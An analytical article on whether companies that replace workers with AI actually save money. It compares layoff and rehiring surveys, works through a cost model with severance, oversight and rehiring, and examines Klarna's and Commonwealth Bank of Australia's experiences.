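In Robert Half's two surveys and Orgvue's follow-up, about a third of the companies that cut jobs for AI had rehired. In the Careerminds poll, 68% had refilled at least a quarter of the eliminated roles. The gap is wider than it looks because a company that restored a single position could count as having rehired in the first three surveys, but it would usually need to restore many more to reach Careerminds' threshold.

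The most likely explanation for the difference between the surveys is that the Careerminds sample contained unusually many companies whose layoffs had gone badly, or that its respondents counted ordinary hiring as refilling. Timing may explain part of it, since Orgvue's fieldwork was five months earlier than Careerminds', but Robert Half's was later and its figure is no higher. Another possible explanation is that HR staff see the whole company while a hiring manager may know only one department, but Orgvue also asked HR managers and got 32%.

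If so, its figures probably overstate the costs as well. If all the companies that lost money in the Careerminds poll (30.9%) were among the 68% that rehired heavily, about 45% of the heavy rehirers lost money. If only 32% of companies that cut jobs for AI rehire, and 45% of those lose money, roughly one in seven would lose money on rehiring. This is an illustration and not an estimate, because it crudely mixes surveys and ignores every expense except rehiring. But it shows how strongly the cost finding depends on who answered.

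Employment records avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's memory or mood. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that the workplace platform Visier analysed data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that employers were rehiring people they had laid off more often than before. But these records don't show whether AI had anything to do with the layoffs, and Visier's analyst called AI a "very convenient explanation for layoffs".

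Surveys of workers can also produce implausible figures. SHL, which sells talent assessments, asked employed adults whether an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them to return. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes an online sample of 1,029 people in the United States and 1,007 in Britain. Hong reports that 19.1% of the Americans answered yes. If that share held for all of the about 160 million people with jobs in the United States, roughly 30 million would have been replaced by AI and asked back. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 121,401 job cuts attributed to AI from January to October 2026, and about 55,000 in 2025. Even if Challenger missed nine cuts in every ten, the total for both periods would be under 2 million.

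Many of SHL's respondents must have meant something milder, such as temporarily losing a task to software, or they weren't reading carefully. Hong's headline also changed the figure from a fifth of all American workers to a fifth of those whom AI had replaced. The more useful result is that, among those who said their employer had asked them back, 51% wanted a substantial pay increase before returning and 42% wanted written guarantees of job security. If employers agree to such terms, rehiring costs them more than a recruiter's fee.

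### What Gartner's comparison of returns adds

Careerminds, Orgvue and Robert Half all looked at how layoffs had turned out for the companies that made them. Gartner (2026) also included companies that hadn't cut staff, so it could compare the two groups. In the third quarter of 2025, it surveyed 350 executives worldwide at businesses that had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and were piloting or using AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), intelligent automation or other autonomous technology. About 80% of the businesses had cut staff, and the share was nearly the same among those with higher ROI from the technology as among those with modest gains or negative results.

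Gartner's headline conclusion is that AI layoffs "do not deliver returns". A made-up example shows how far the data can support this. Suppose 150 of the 350 businesses had higher returns and 200 had lower ones, and exactly 80% of each group had cut staff. Businesses that cut staff would then be just as likely to have higher returns as those that didn't.

| | Higher return | Lower or negative return | Share with a higher return |
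|---|---|---|---|
| Cut staff | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| Did not cut staff | 30 | 40 | 43% |

Gartner found that businesses that cut staff were just as likely to have a higher return as those that didn't, which counts against the idea that layoffs are how companies make AI pay. People who quote Gartner to support the 75% claim overlook that the result counts equally against the idea that layoffs ruin the return. If layoffs did, businesses that had cut staff would be more common in the group with lower returns.

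Equal rates don't prove that the cuts had no effect, either. Companies with successful AI may cut jobs because the software does the work, while companies with failing AI may cut jobs because they have overspent and need cash. The rates could then be equal even though the layoffs had different causes and, most likely, different results. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't distinguish a company that cut 1% of its staff from one that cut 20%. Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst behind the study, told Angelo that the layoffs looked like a one-time exercise "by many in small amounts". Small cuts could hardly change the return on a large technology programme, whether or not they were wise.

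Only about 70 of the 350 businesses had kept all their staff, so chance could also affect the comparison. With numbers like those in the example, the share with higher returns could differ between the two groups by 13 points in either direction without the difference being statistically significant.

The executives were also judging the return on the technology, not on the layoffs. Poitevin accepts that workforce reductions "may create budget room", and a company could save money this way even if its AI project earned nothing. The comparison can't show how large the saving was or whether severance and other costs used it up.

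Poitevin attributes the best returns to people amplification, Gartner's version of augmentation, and may well be right. But a company has more reason to train people to use AI that already works, so the success may have led to the training.

Orgvue's *Fortune 500 companies struggling to deliver tangible benefits from AI* (2026) makes a similar comparison, using the annual reports of 475 of the largest American companies instead of opinions. Revenue grew by 12.2% at the companies that expanded both revenue and headcount, and by 6.8% at those that increased revenue with fewer people. Orgvue treats this as evidence that investing in people pays. But companies with fast-growing sales need more staff, so the growth may have caused the hiring. A company whose revenue grows by 6.8% with a smaller payroll can also easily be the more profitable one.

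In the filings, 52% of the companies reported restructuring, with severance totaling $49.4 billion, an average of about $200 million for each company that did so. Fewer than 10% of those companies mentioned AI or automation in connection with the restructuring. Severance costs don't appear in Careerminds' published results.

### Customer service, where few employers had cut jobs

Customer service is among the most obvious places to replace people with AI, because so much of the work consists of answering routine questions in writing or by phone. Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service and support leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20%, or about 64 of them, had reduced the number of agents because of AI. (Agents here are the human staff who deal with customers.)

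Gartner's other survey put workforce reductions at 80% only weeks earlier, but the two figures don't conflict. The 80% covers reductions anywhere in very large businesses that were already trying out autonomous technology, apparently for any reason, while the 20% covers only cuts due to AI in one department. The 20% is therefore a better guide to how often AI replaces workers, though it relies on leaders' own view of the cause. In January 2026, Gartner attributed just 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 to AI making employees more productive. That definition leaves out companies that cut jobs because they expected AI to do the work later.

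A larger group in the customer service survey, 55%, had kept staffing stable while handling more customers. Surveys of layoffs don't measure this saving. If AI helps 100 agents handle 20% more calls, the company avoids hiring about 20 people, and its labour cost per call falls by a sixth. The price of the software reduces the saving, but the company doesn't have to pay severance or rehire anyone.

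Some 42% of the organisations in the survey were hiring for specialised positions such as AI strategists, conversational AI designers and automation analysts, a cost that would not show up in answers to a question about rehiring. These specialists probably earn more than the agents whose work they automate. According to a later Gartner release, nearly 80% of the organisations planned to move at least some agents into new roles, and 84% planned to add new skills to frontline jobs. Gartner did not publish how much the roughly 64 organisations with fewer agents had saved.

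### What each survey measured

All of the results below are self-reported. The Careerminds poll is included for comparison.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome measured | Result | Bearing on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orgvue, February–March 2025 | 1,163 senior leaders in eight countries | Regret | 39% cut jobs because of AI; 55% of those admitted wrong decisions | Very little |
| Orgvue, September 2025 | 300 US HR managers | Rehiring | 32% of those that cut jobs for AI savings rehired | Indirect; suggests savings fell short |
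| Robert Half, 2026 | Over 2,000 US hiring managers | Rehiring | 32% of those that cut roles after adopting AI restored them | Indirect; no amounts |
| Gartner, third quarter of 2025 | 350 executives at firms with at least $1 billion in revenue | Staff cuts, compared by ROI | About 80% cut staff, at nearly equal rates for high and low returns | Return on the technology, not on the cuts |
| Gartner, October 2025 | 321 customer service leaders | Staff cuts due to AI | 20% had fewer agents | None |
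| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 HR professionals, of whom about 473 reported technology-driven layoffs | Gain or loss after rehiring | 30.9% lost money, 42.4% broke even, 26.7% came out ahead | Direct, but probably incomplete |

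## How replacing workers can cost more than it saves

When a company replaces workers with AI, the saved pay is easy to add up, but the costs are harder to total because they come at different times. The company owes severance at once, pays for software and supervision every month, and pays to rehire people only if the AI can't do the work. Together, these costs can exceed the saved pay, even when the AI is far cheaper than the workers it replaced.

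### The arithmetic

Suppose a company cuts N jobs and adds up the result over T years:

Net saving = NwT − rNw(T − t) − Ns − (A + V + E)T − rNh

NwT is what the company would have spent on those jobs if it had kept them. If it refills a share r of them after t years, it spends rNw(T − t) on them over the rest of the period. It also pays severance on every job it cut (Ns), the yearly running costs of the replacement (A, V and E), and hiring and training costs for the refilled jobs (rNh). The values below are invented.

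| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Jobs cut | 100 |
| w | Loaded labour cost per job per year (pay, taxes, benefits and overheads) | $80,000 |
| s | Severance per job | $20,000 |
| A | AI spending per year | $1.0m |
| V | Oversight per year (staff time spent checking and correcting the AI's output) | $1.2m |
| E | Errors and lost custom per year | $0.3m |
| r | Share of jobs refilled | Varies |
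| t | Time until the company refills them | Six months |
| h | Hiring and training cost per refilled job | $30,000 |

If the company refills none of the jobs, it avoids $8.0m of labour costs in the first year and spends $2.0m on severance and $2.5m on running costs, for a net saving of $3.5m. If it refills half the jobs after six months, it also spends $2.0m on half a year's pay for 50 people and $1.5m on hiring them, so it breaks even. If it refills 70%, it loses $1.4m.

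| Jobs refilled | First year | Each later year | Total after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$3.5m | +$5.5m | +$14.5m |
| 25% | +$1.75m | +$3.5m | +$8.75m |
| 50% | $0 | +$1.5m | +$3.0m |
| 60% | −$0.7m | +$0.7m | +$0.7m |
| 70% | −$1.4m | −$0.1m | −$1.6m |

In every row the AI, its supervisors and its mistakes cost $2.5m a year, less than a third of what the 100 employees cost. So a company can correctly calculate that AI is much cheaper than its staff and still lose money by laying them off. The result in this example depends mostly on how many of the jobs the company has to refill, since every ten add $0.7m to its costs in the first year.

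On the narrower comparison Careerminds apparently asked for, even the company that refilled 70% of its jobs had a net saving in the first year, because it saved $5.2m in pay and spent $2.1m on rehiring.

The bottom row may look worse than the result would be in practice, because it assumes that running costs stay at $2.5m however many people come back. That would happen if the company had signed a fixed contract or still used the software for part of every job. If the company could cut those costs in proportion to the jobs refilled, it would pay $0.75m a year after refilling 70% of them and save $1.65m in each later year. Companies therefore take much less risk if they can cancel the AI when it disappoints.

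The formula leaves out installation, which might add a large cost in the first year. It also leaves out any new business that faster service brings in and the savings from jobs that a growing company never has to create.

### How long to wait before judging

Whether the company that refills half its jobs reports a loss or a gain depends on when it is surveyed. At six months, just before it refills the jobs, it is $0.75m ahead. Paying for the new hires puts it $0.75m behind. It breaks even at 12 months and is $1.5m ahead at 24 months.

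Some of the companies that reported breaking even in the Careerminds poll have probably saved money since. Executives often expect to wait longer than a year for results. Deloitte, a consulting firm, reports in *AI tokens* that nearly half of the leaders in its 2025 American survey thought returns from AI would take up to three years.

But waiting only helps if the company saves money each year once it has paid for severance and rehiring. In the example, running costs of $2.5m equal the cost of about 31 employees, so at least 32 of the 100 jobs have to stay closed. The company that refilled 70 jobs has only 30 closed, so its total losses grow a little each year. Most of the companies in the table would look better in a poll taken after three years, but that one would look worse.

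### How much companies spend on AI

The example's $1.0m a year for AI is about $83,000 a month, which is less than some companies report spending. Zapier's *Companies spend six figures on AI* (2026) reports that 52% of companies spend more than $100,000 a month. Zapier sells automation software, and its figure covers all of a company's AI spending. The cost of replacing 100 people might be a small part of that.

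Surveys of unexpected AI bills became common in 2026, and most come from firms that sell help with the problem. The work-software company Asana polled British IT leaders, and TechRadar reported the results in *Most businesses say they've been caught out by unexpected high AI bills*. Mavvrik, which sells software for controlling AI costs, published *AI Bill Shock Hits the Boardroom* (2026), and the cloud services firm DoiT commissioned a survey of finance leaders. Consultants and software vendors produced others, including McKinsey's *The cost of intelligence*, KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) and Retool's *How tech leaders are handling AI cost management*.

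| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asana, in TechRadar, June 2026 | Work-management software | British IT leaders | 82% had unplanned AI cost increases in the past year |
| Mavvrik, April–May 2026 | AI cost-management software | 396 large organisations | 62% changed a business decision because of an unexpected AI cost; 33% froze spending |
| DoiT, February 2026 | Cloud cost services | 500 finance leaders in the US and UK | 89% of the self-rated best cost managers had overruns; their overspend averaged about 31% |
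| McKinsey, May 2026 | Consulting, including on AI costs | 75 people | 93% exceeded their AI budgets |
| Retool, 2026 | Software for building internal tools | 101 leaders | 43% over budget, 34% on track, 24% under |
| KPMG, April–May 2026 | Consulting, including on AI costs | 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries | 29% had difficulty understanding and controlling operating costs |

The share over budget ranges from 43% to 93%, too wide a gap to be chance, even in samples this small. Other publications repeat McKinsey's 93% most often. It comes from a survey about managing AI spending with only 75 qualified respondents, according to MarketScale's *60% of agentic AI costs go to response refinement*. People whose job is to control AI spending probably work at companies where it has become a problem. Retool's respondents were more ordinary, and most were on or under budget.

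As with the 75% claim, some figures became larger when they were repeated. Mavvrik reported that 40% of organisations had taken a surprise AI cost to the board. CIO Dive, a trade site for technology executives, reported this as "nearly half".

Later surveys had mixed results. In November, Cawley (2026), in *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs*, reported that another majority had unexpectedly large bills. But surveys by the consulting firm EY point the other way on total spending. In April 2025, 35% of respondents expected their organisations to be spending at least $10 million on AI a year later. In spring 2026, only 23% were, according to TechInformed's *Token costs change how companies spend on AI, EY finds*. EY may have surveyed different companies the second time, so this doesn't prove that any company spent less than planned, but it suggests that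 unexpectedly large bills are not universal. In a larger McKinsey survey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that operating costs had constrained AI use at about a fifth of organisations, while most planned to invest more.

The size of an overrun matters more than how many companies had one. In DoiT's survey, the companies that rated themselves best at managing costs overspent by an average of 31%. In the worked example, an overrun of that size would add about $0.3m to the AI bill. The company that refilled half its jobs would go from breaking even to a small loss, while the company that refilled none would still save $3.2m in the first year. In an earlier Mavvrik survey covered by CFO Dive, nearly one company in four missed its AI cost forecast by more than 50%. A 50% overrun would reduce the saving of the company that refilled no jobs by only a seventh.

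### What KPMG asked, and what the headline added

In July, TechRadar's *CEOs are being left baffled at the high cost* linked KPMG's results to layoffs, presenting them as evidence that "sacking human workers isn't resulting in huge savings". KPMG had asked companies about the cost and management of AI, whatever they used it for, but not about replaced workers. Many of the companies may have replaced nobody.

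The results bear on the running costs of replacing workers with AI agents. Among KPMG's respondents, 49% had narrowed or delayed their use of agents because costs had begun to outweigh the value. Another fifth or so had questioned a deployment without changing it. Agents therefore don't always pay for themselves, but many companies cut their AI spending when it isn't worthwhile, which limits the loss when a replacement fails.

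Only 35% of respondents could fully see and monitor what their AI systems cost to run, while 42% found the costs "somewhat visible" and 13% saw them only when the bill arrived. The American part of the survey, KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), covered 204 leaders at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, and 26% of them had full visibility. McKinsey's consultants often find that companies can't account for 20–30% of their AI spending. HR managers like those in the Careerminds poll are unlikely to know more about these costs.

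KPMG uses these figures to argue for better cost tracking, and its report includes a page on how KPMG can help. Organisations with full visibility were five times as likely to report an established return on investment, 15% against 3%. But a company whose AI is earning money has more reason to keep careful accounts, so the tracking may not have caused the return.

### Why bills rise while prices fall

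AI companies usually charge by the token, a small unit of text or other data that a model reads or produces. For a model about as capable as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, the price of a million tokens fell from $20 to $0.07, MarketScale reported, citing Stanford University's AI Index. Yet company spending on language models tripled in the 12 months to the end of 2025.

These facts are compatible because a bill also depends on how many tokens each task takes and how many tasks the company hands over. A simple chatbot reads a question and answers it once. An agent may plan the work, look things up, call other software, check the result and try again, and every step uses more tokens. Gartner estimated in March 2026 that agents need five to 30 times as much processing per task as simple chatbots, according to TechCityNG. If a task takes five times as many tokens, the price per token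 has to fall by 80% to keep the cost of the task the same, and if it takes 30 times as many, the price has to fall by about 97%.

Companies also tend not to buy the models whose prices have fallen furthest. McKinsey found that employees often choose premium models by default because they can't easily judge when a cheaper one would do. Budgeting is also hard because the same task can use up to 30 times as many tokens in one run as in another.

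Some companies' AI bills have risen because the pricing changed. Companies used to buy many AI tools for a fixed fee per user, so a heavy user cost the same as a light one. *Why AI Spending Is Soaring* (Daly, 2026) described in November how usage-based charges have been replacing those licences. For example, the yearly Anthropic bill of Pylon, which makes customer-support software, was set to rise from about $400,000 to $1.4 million because the company was about to pass 150 users and would then have to pay separately for tokens. Murphy (2026), who runs the AI translation company Smartling, stressed in *AI will get cheaper. Enterprise AI bills probably won’t* that the projected increase was not caused by a surge in use.

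Uber's overrun seems to have been about as large. ITPro's *IT leaders are being stung by "unexpected" AI costs* reports that Uber is believed to have spent its annual AI budget in four months and then capped employees' token use. At that pace, a full year would have cost three times the budget. For the company that refilled half the jobs it cut, an AI bill three times as large as planned would turn a yearly saving of $1.5m into a loss of $0.5m. If that company had refilled none of them, it would still save $3.5m in each later year.

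Smaller companies have had the same experience. Engineers at two firms, one large and one a young start-up, told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that token spending had risen about tenfold in six months. Part of the increase across the industry came from "tokenmaxxing", in which developers run AI agents mainly to climb their company's ranking of token use.

Cases like these are weak evidence about replacing workers, because much of the money is spent on AI for people who still have their jobs. Pylon's 150 seats are licences for its own employees, and the developers climbing the rankings were still employed too. A company's total AI bill may triple because its staff use the tools three times as much, while the cost of the AI that answers calls in place of 100 former agents falls. To test the claim in the August headlines, a company would need to separate these two costs, which few seem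 able to do.

### Checking the output

In the worked example, oversight costs $1.2m a year, more than the $1.0m spent on the AI. The $1.2m pays for 15 full-time employees to supervise work that 100 people used to do. This oversight figure is invented, but it isn't obviously too high. In KPMG's American survey, 52% of respondents said their main safeguard for AI agents would be a person who validates the output, and 43% named a lack of oversight skills as one of their biggest challenges. Unexpected oversight was the most common complaint in the Careerminds poll.

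The best-known figure for rework comes from Workday, which sells HR and finance software. It surveyed more than 3,000 employees in November 2025, half of them in leadership roles. *AI speeds up work but fails to deliver real business value*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reported that 85% were saving one to seven hours a week with AI, but that nearly 40% of the value was lost to rework and misalignment. These figures are employees' own estimates, as Workday did not time their work. Workday recommends spending more on training and redesigning jobs, which may be right but also suits its interests as a seller of HR software.

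Rework on that scale can force a company to rehire if it based its layoffs on the hours AI appeared to save. If each of a firm's 1,000 employees saves four hours in a 40-hour week, the firm appears to have 100 more people than it needs. But if correcting the AI takes 40% of the saved time, the real saving is 2.4 hours each, or 60 people's work. A firm that cuts 100 jobs is then 40 people short. In the worked example, refilling those 40 jobs would reduce the first-year saving from $3.5m to $0.7m.

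Even 60 job cuts is an optimistic estimate, because saving 1,000 workers a couple of hours a week each doesn't free up 60 jobs unless somebody reorganises the work so that fewer people can do it.

Asana's survey gives a rough idea of what correction costs. It found that 37% of knowledge workers spent at least half an hour a day correcting AI output. Half an hour is a sixteenth of an eight-hour day, so for an employee who costs $80,000 a year, it comes to $5,000 a year. It would take 240 such employees to reach the example's $1.2m. This time doesn't appear on any supplier's invoice, and payroll is the same whether employees spend it on their own work or on correcting the AI's. Asana attributes the problem to AI's lack of context about a company's goals and workflows, and it sells software meant to provide that context.

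Murphy uses translation to show how the cost of corrections can cancel out a saving. Suppose a human translator charges $100 for a document and an AI system drafts a translation for $5. If an editor needs $60 worth of time to fix the draft, the company saves $35. If the editor needs $95 worth, the company saves nothing, even though the AI's price is 95% lower than the translator's.

*The economics of AI*, from ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security professionals, recommends the same kind of comparison, done task by task and including oversight and errors. It also cites Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, who said that his team's computing power cost more than its employees. An AI team at a chipmaker is very different from a typical office, so his remark is of little use for judging a call centre or an accounts department.

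### Errors and work left undone

The cost of errors is harder to estimate than the cost of preventing them. In Asana's survey, 53% of respondents reported that an AI tool or agent had taken an action in the past year that caused harm, such as financial, legal or reputational damage. The published result does not include the cost of this harm, which could range from a mistaken refund to a lawsuit. DataRobot (2025), which sells a platform for building agents, listed fixing hallucinations (false statements that an AI presents as fact) among the top unexpected expenses of using agents.

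Averages may not help much either, because a survey of a few hundred companies could easily miss the rare disasters that account for most of the money lost. A company that runs a 1% risk each year of a $30m mistake has an expected cost of $0.3m a year, the value in the worked example, but in most years it would lose nothing and report no loss.

The example probably also understates this cost for companies that refill many jobs. When the company brings back 50 people after six months, the formula counts the $2.0m in pay it saved while their jobs were empty as a gain. But if the company needs those people, their work presumably either wasn't getting done in those six months or was falling to overstretched colleagues. If that work was worth at least what the company used to pay for it, the company lost about $2.0m in the first year rather than breaking even.

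### Severance and hiring again

Severance is a large one-time cost. The $20,000 in the example is three months of an employee's loaded cost. If the company refills none of the jobs, it recovers its severance payments in a little over four months. Even if severance were twice as high, the company would still save $1.5m in the first year. Severance mainly hurts companies that reverse the layoff, because they paid people to leave jobs they then have to refill. Orgvue's severance total covers every kind of restructuring, so it doesn't show the typical cost of AI-attributed layoffs.

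The cost of hiring and training a replacement has the weakest evidence relative to its importance to the argument. Hale (2026), in *'Their relationship with the company could be permanently altered'*, for example, warned in November that rehiring laid-off workers could be expensive. But the Careerminds, Orgvue and Robert Half results don't include an amount per refilled job, and the example's $30,000 is an assumption. The company that refills half its jobs saves $1.0m in the first year if each refill costs $10,000, but loses $1.5m if each costs $60,000.

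Pay increases may eventually cost more than hiring and training. In SHL's survey, about half of the workers whose employers had asked them back wanted a substantial pay increase. If the company's 50 returning employees each got 20% more, the increases would cost $0.8m a year, about half of its later yearly saving. By the end of the third year, they would have cost $2.0m, more than the $1.5m spent on hiring and training. Employers who refill the jobs overseas at lower wages, as Forrester expects many to do, would spend less on pay instead.

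### Why a loss in 2025 need not recur

The main objection to generalizing from failed replacements is that AI keeps getting cheaper and better. Losses from layoffs in 2025 reflect that year's prices and models. Running costs don't have to fall far to change the outcome. If they fell by a fifth, from $2.5m to $2.0m, the company that refilled 70% of its jobs would go from losing $0.1m a year to saving $0.4m. It would still need three and a half years to recover the $1.4m it lost in the first year.

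Some evidence suggests that companies can cut their AI spending this much. About a third of the organisations in McKinsey's survey had already cut theirs by 20–30% through measures such as sending simple tasks to cheaper models. Storing the unchanging part of an instruction, so that the model doesn't reprocess it each time, can lower the cost of that repeated text by up to about 90%. McKinsey sells advice on such measures, but the methods are ordinary engineering. Interest in them is also growing. In KPMG's survey, the share of leaders whose strategy was strongly influenced by access to cheaper models rose from 15% to 22% in three months.

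Better models should help even more by reducing the number of jobs a company has to refill. If an improved system left only 20% of the jobs to refill instead of 50%, the example company would save $2.1m in its first year instead of breaking even, with no change in prices. The cost of oversight may fall more slowly than the error rate, because a reviewer looking for one mistake in 100 answers has to read nearly as much as one looking for ten. The company saves on review only when it trusts the system enough to check just a sample of the answers.

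But the AI spending for a given job could also rise. Murphy points out that many companies adopted AI with introductory prices, generous discounts and bundled usage, and those arrangements are expiring. EY (2026) found in July that most senior leaders were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs. A company that broke even on a discounted plan in 2025 might lose money in 2026 using the same software for the same work.

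In the worked example, these two changes nearly cancel out in the first year. If the AI bill triples to $3.0m while the share of jobs refilled falls from 50% to 20%, the company saves $0.1m that year, roughly breaking even. In each later year it saves $1.9m instead of $1.5m.

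## Companies that replaced staff with AI and what happened next

Few companies publish enough data for a calculation like the one above. The Swedish payments company Klarna comes closest, because it has made large claims about its AI and now publishes quarterly accounts as a company listed in New York. Journalists have cited it as proof both that AI can replace workers and that it can't.

### Klarna's assistant

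In February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents and resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year.

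The 700 figure is an estimate of workload, not a count of people who lost their jobs. Shein (2025) wrote in *'We Acted Too Quickly'* that Klarna had replaced about 700 customer service employees with AI from 2022 onwards, which seems to confuse the estimate with a layoff. Klarna did lay off 700 people in 2022, but more than a year before it launched the AI assistant, and TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* pointed out that the two numbers are unconnected.

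The figure of 700 isn't obviously inflated as an estimate of workload. It means about 3,300 chats a month for each agent, or one every three minutes of working time. If a chat used to take 11 minutes, each agent would have been handling nearly four at once, which is busy but possible when customers type slowly. The speed comparison is less fair to the human agents. Julie Geller, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told CX Dive (2025), a trade site on customer experience, that the assistant takes the common, simple requests and leaves the slow ones to people.

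Klarna's workforce shrank quickly over the same period. It fell from 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to the trade site Banking Dive (2025). By the end of 2025, it was 49% below the 2022 level. Most of the reduction apparently happened without layoffs. Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* reported that Klarna had stopped hiring and used AI to do the work of people who left.

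A hiring freeze is a much cheaper way to replace workers than layoffs, because the company pays no severance. In the worked example, the company that refilled half its jobs only broke even in the first year, but without severance it would have been $2.0m ahead. However, a freeze is slower, and the company can't choose who leaves. A company that replaced people only through a hiring freeze could have saved a great deal, but the Careerminds poll would not have included it.

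### What Klarna's accounts can tell

Klarna is unusual among companies that claim savings from AI because its accounts have a line for customer service and operations. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator. The 2022 figure comes from Fintech Takes (2025), which analysed Klarna's listing documents.

| Period | Full-time employees at the end | Customer service and operations | Share of revenue |
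|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,527 | $287m | About 15% |
| 2023 | 4,352 | $240m | 10.5% |
| 2024 | 3,422 | $203m | 7.2% |
| 2025 | About 2,800 | $207m | 5.9% |
| First half of 2026 | Not given | $113m (six months) | About 5.5% |

Klarna spent 28% less on customer service in 2025 than in 2022, while its business grew a lot. How much of the credit belongs to the AI assistant is another matter. Fintech Takes noticed that costs fell by $47m in 2023, before the assistant existed, and by only $37m in 2024, after it launched. The objection to that comparison is that Klarna was serving more customers in 2024. But as a share of revenue, service costs fell by roughly three-tenths in both years, so the assistant at best kept up a trend that was already under way. (That may still be an achievement, since the easiest savings usually come first.)

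The size of Klarna's saving also depends on the comparison. Its service costs were $33m lower in 2025 than in 2023. If they had grown in line with revenue, they would have reached about $370m, so by that standard Klarna saved $163m. The $163m figure is probably too high, because some of the extra revenue was interest on loans, which doesn't necessarily bring more questions from customers.

By Klarna's own measure, its customer service cost per transaction fell from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, CX Dive reported. At the old rate, service in the first quarter of 2025 would have cost about $35m more, or about $140m more over a year. In November 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, credited the AI assistant with a much smaller saving of around $60m and said it did the work of 853 agents, according to CXM (2025), a customer experience publication. It isn't clear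 whether the $60m was for one year or the whole period since launch.

None of these amounts is a net saving, because the cost of the AI itself is probably recorded elsewhere in the accounts. Klarna's spending on technology and product development rose by $97m between 2023 and 2025. If about a third of that increase went on customer service AI, it would offset the $33m saving. With the more generous figure of $163m, Klarna would still have saved $66m even if the entire increase had gone on the assistant. Some of it must have gone on other things, since the company was also launching a payment card and new kinds of loan.

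Klarna also gave part of its savings to the remaining staff. According to Entrepreneur, average pay rose by nearly 60% while headcount fell from 5,527 to about 2,907. On those figures, the total pay bill fell by only about a sixth. Some of the rise in average pay may be due to a change in the mix of staff, because technology employees, who tend to earn more, now make up a larger share of the workforce.

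Klarna's overall profits and losses are poor evidence of whether AI helped or hurt the company, because they mostly reflect other things. It made a net profit of $21m in 2024, but it had gained $171m by selling its checkout business. It then lost $273m in 2025, when it set aside $299m more for bad loans than the year before, while customer service costs rose by $4m.

### How far Klarna went back to people

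In May 2025, Klarna announced that it was hiring human customer service agents again. Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg it was critical to be clear to customers that "there will always be a human if you want", Shein reported. Many articles have since described Klarna's use of AI in customer service as a failed experiment.

Klarna's reversal was small relative to its cuts. The assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries when the company began hiring, and the workforce fell by almost another fifth in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported revenue of nearly $1.4m per employee, four times the 2022 level. That implies a workforce of between 2,700 and 2,900, so Klarna had stopped shrinking quickly but had not grown back. These totals would exclude any agents who work for outside contractors.

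Klarna gave service quality as its reason. It wanted people for "empathy, expertise, and real conversations", but also said that customer satisfaction had held steady since the assistant arrived. Both may be true, since customers with simple questions may be happy with the assistant while those disputing a debt are furious, and an average score can hide that difference.

Klarna's service costs have risen since then. They were $53m in the third quarter of 2025, up from $44m a year earlier (Klarna, 2025), and $58m in the second quarter of 2026, up from $51m (Klarna, 2026). In the first half of 2026, they were 11% higher than a year earlier, while revenue grew by about 35%. The accounts don't separate the new human agents' pay from other service costs, and exchange rates account for some of the rise. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, service costs rose by 10% as reported but by only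 2% after Klarna adjusted for exchange rates.

So Klarna's return to human agents has not eliminated the saving. Even if the whole increase in the first half of 2026 had gone to paying those agents, Klarna would be spending about $226m a year on service, well below the $287m it spent in 2022. Its overall results remain mixed, with a $9m profit in the second quarter and a $65m loss in the third, which Klarna (2026) reported in November.

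Of the companies discussed here, Klarna is the best example of staff cuts that lasted and savings that appear in published accounts, though it is a weaker example of AI doing all the work of the staff it replaced.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs because a new AI "voice bot" was sorting incoming calls. The jobs made up under 2% of its contact centre staff of about 2,400. On 21 August, the bank reversed the decision. In a statement published in Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*, it admitted that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs had not been redundant.

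Calls had been rising while the bank prepared to cut the staff who answered them. Managers offered overtime and put team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union, which had campaigned against the cuts.

Accounts of the bot's performance differ. The Market Online's *'Not redundant'* (2025) reported that the bank had expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but that calls rose instead. The Augusta-Margaret River Times' *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, drawing on the Australian Financial Review, reported that the bank insisted the bot had achieved the reduction but conceded that calls had gone up anyway.

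The second version is possible. Suppose staff were answering 50,000 calls a week, the bot took 2,000 of them, and customers made 5,000 more calls for some unrelated reason. The bot would have done what the bank bought it for, but staff would still have 53,000 calls to answer. The mistake would then have been in the forecast of demand. Gross went further in *Companies That Bet Big on AI Are Having Second Thoughts* and wrote that the bot contributed to the higher call volumes. That could have happened if, for instance, callers gave up on the bot and rang again, but neither the bank's statement nor the union's account establishes it.

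The bank fully reversed the 45 job cuts, letting the employees keep their roles, move elsewhere in the bank or take redundancy. Cootamundra Herald's *Commonwealth Bank reverses AI chatbot job cuts, admits error* put the bank's total job cuts at 90, so the reversal covered about half of them. The bank apologised for how it had assessed the jobs, but didn't announce that it was withdrawing the bot.

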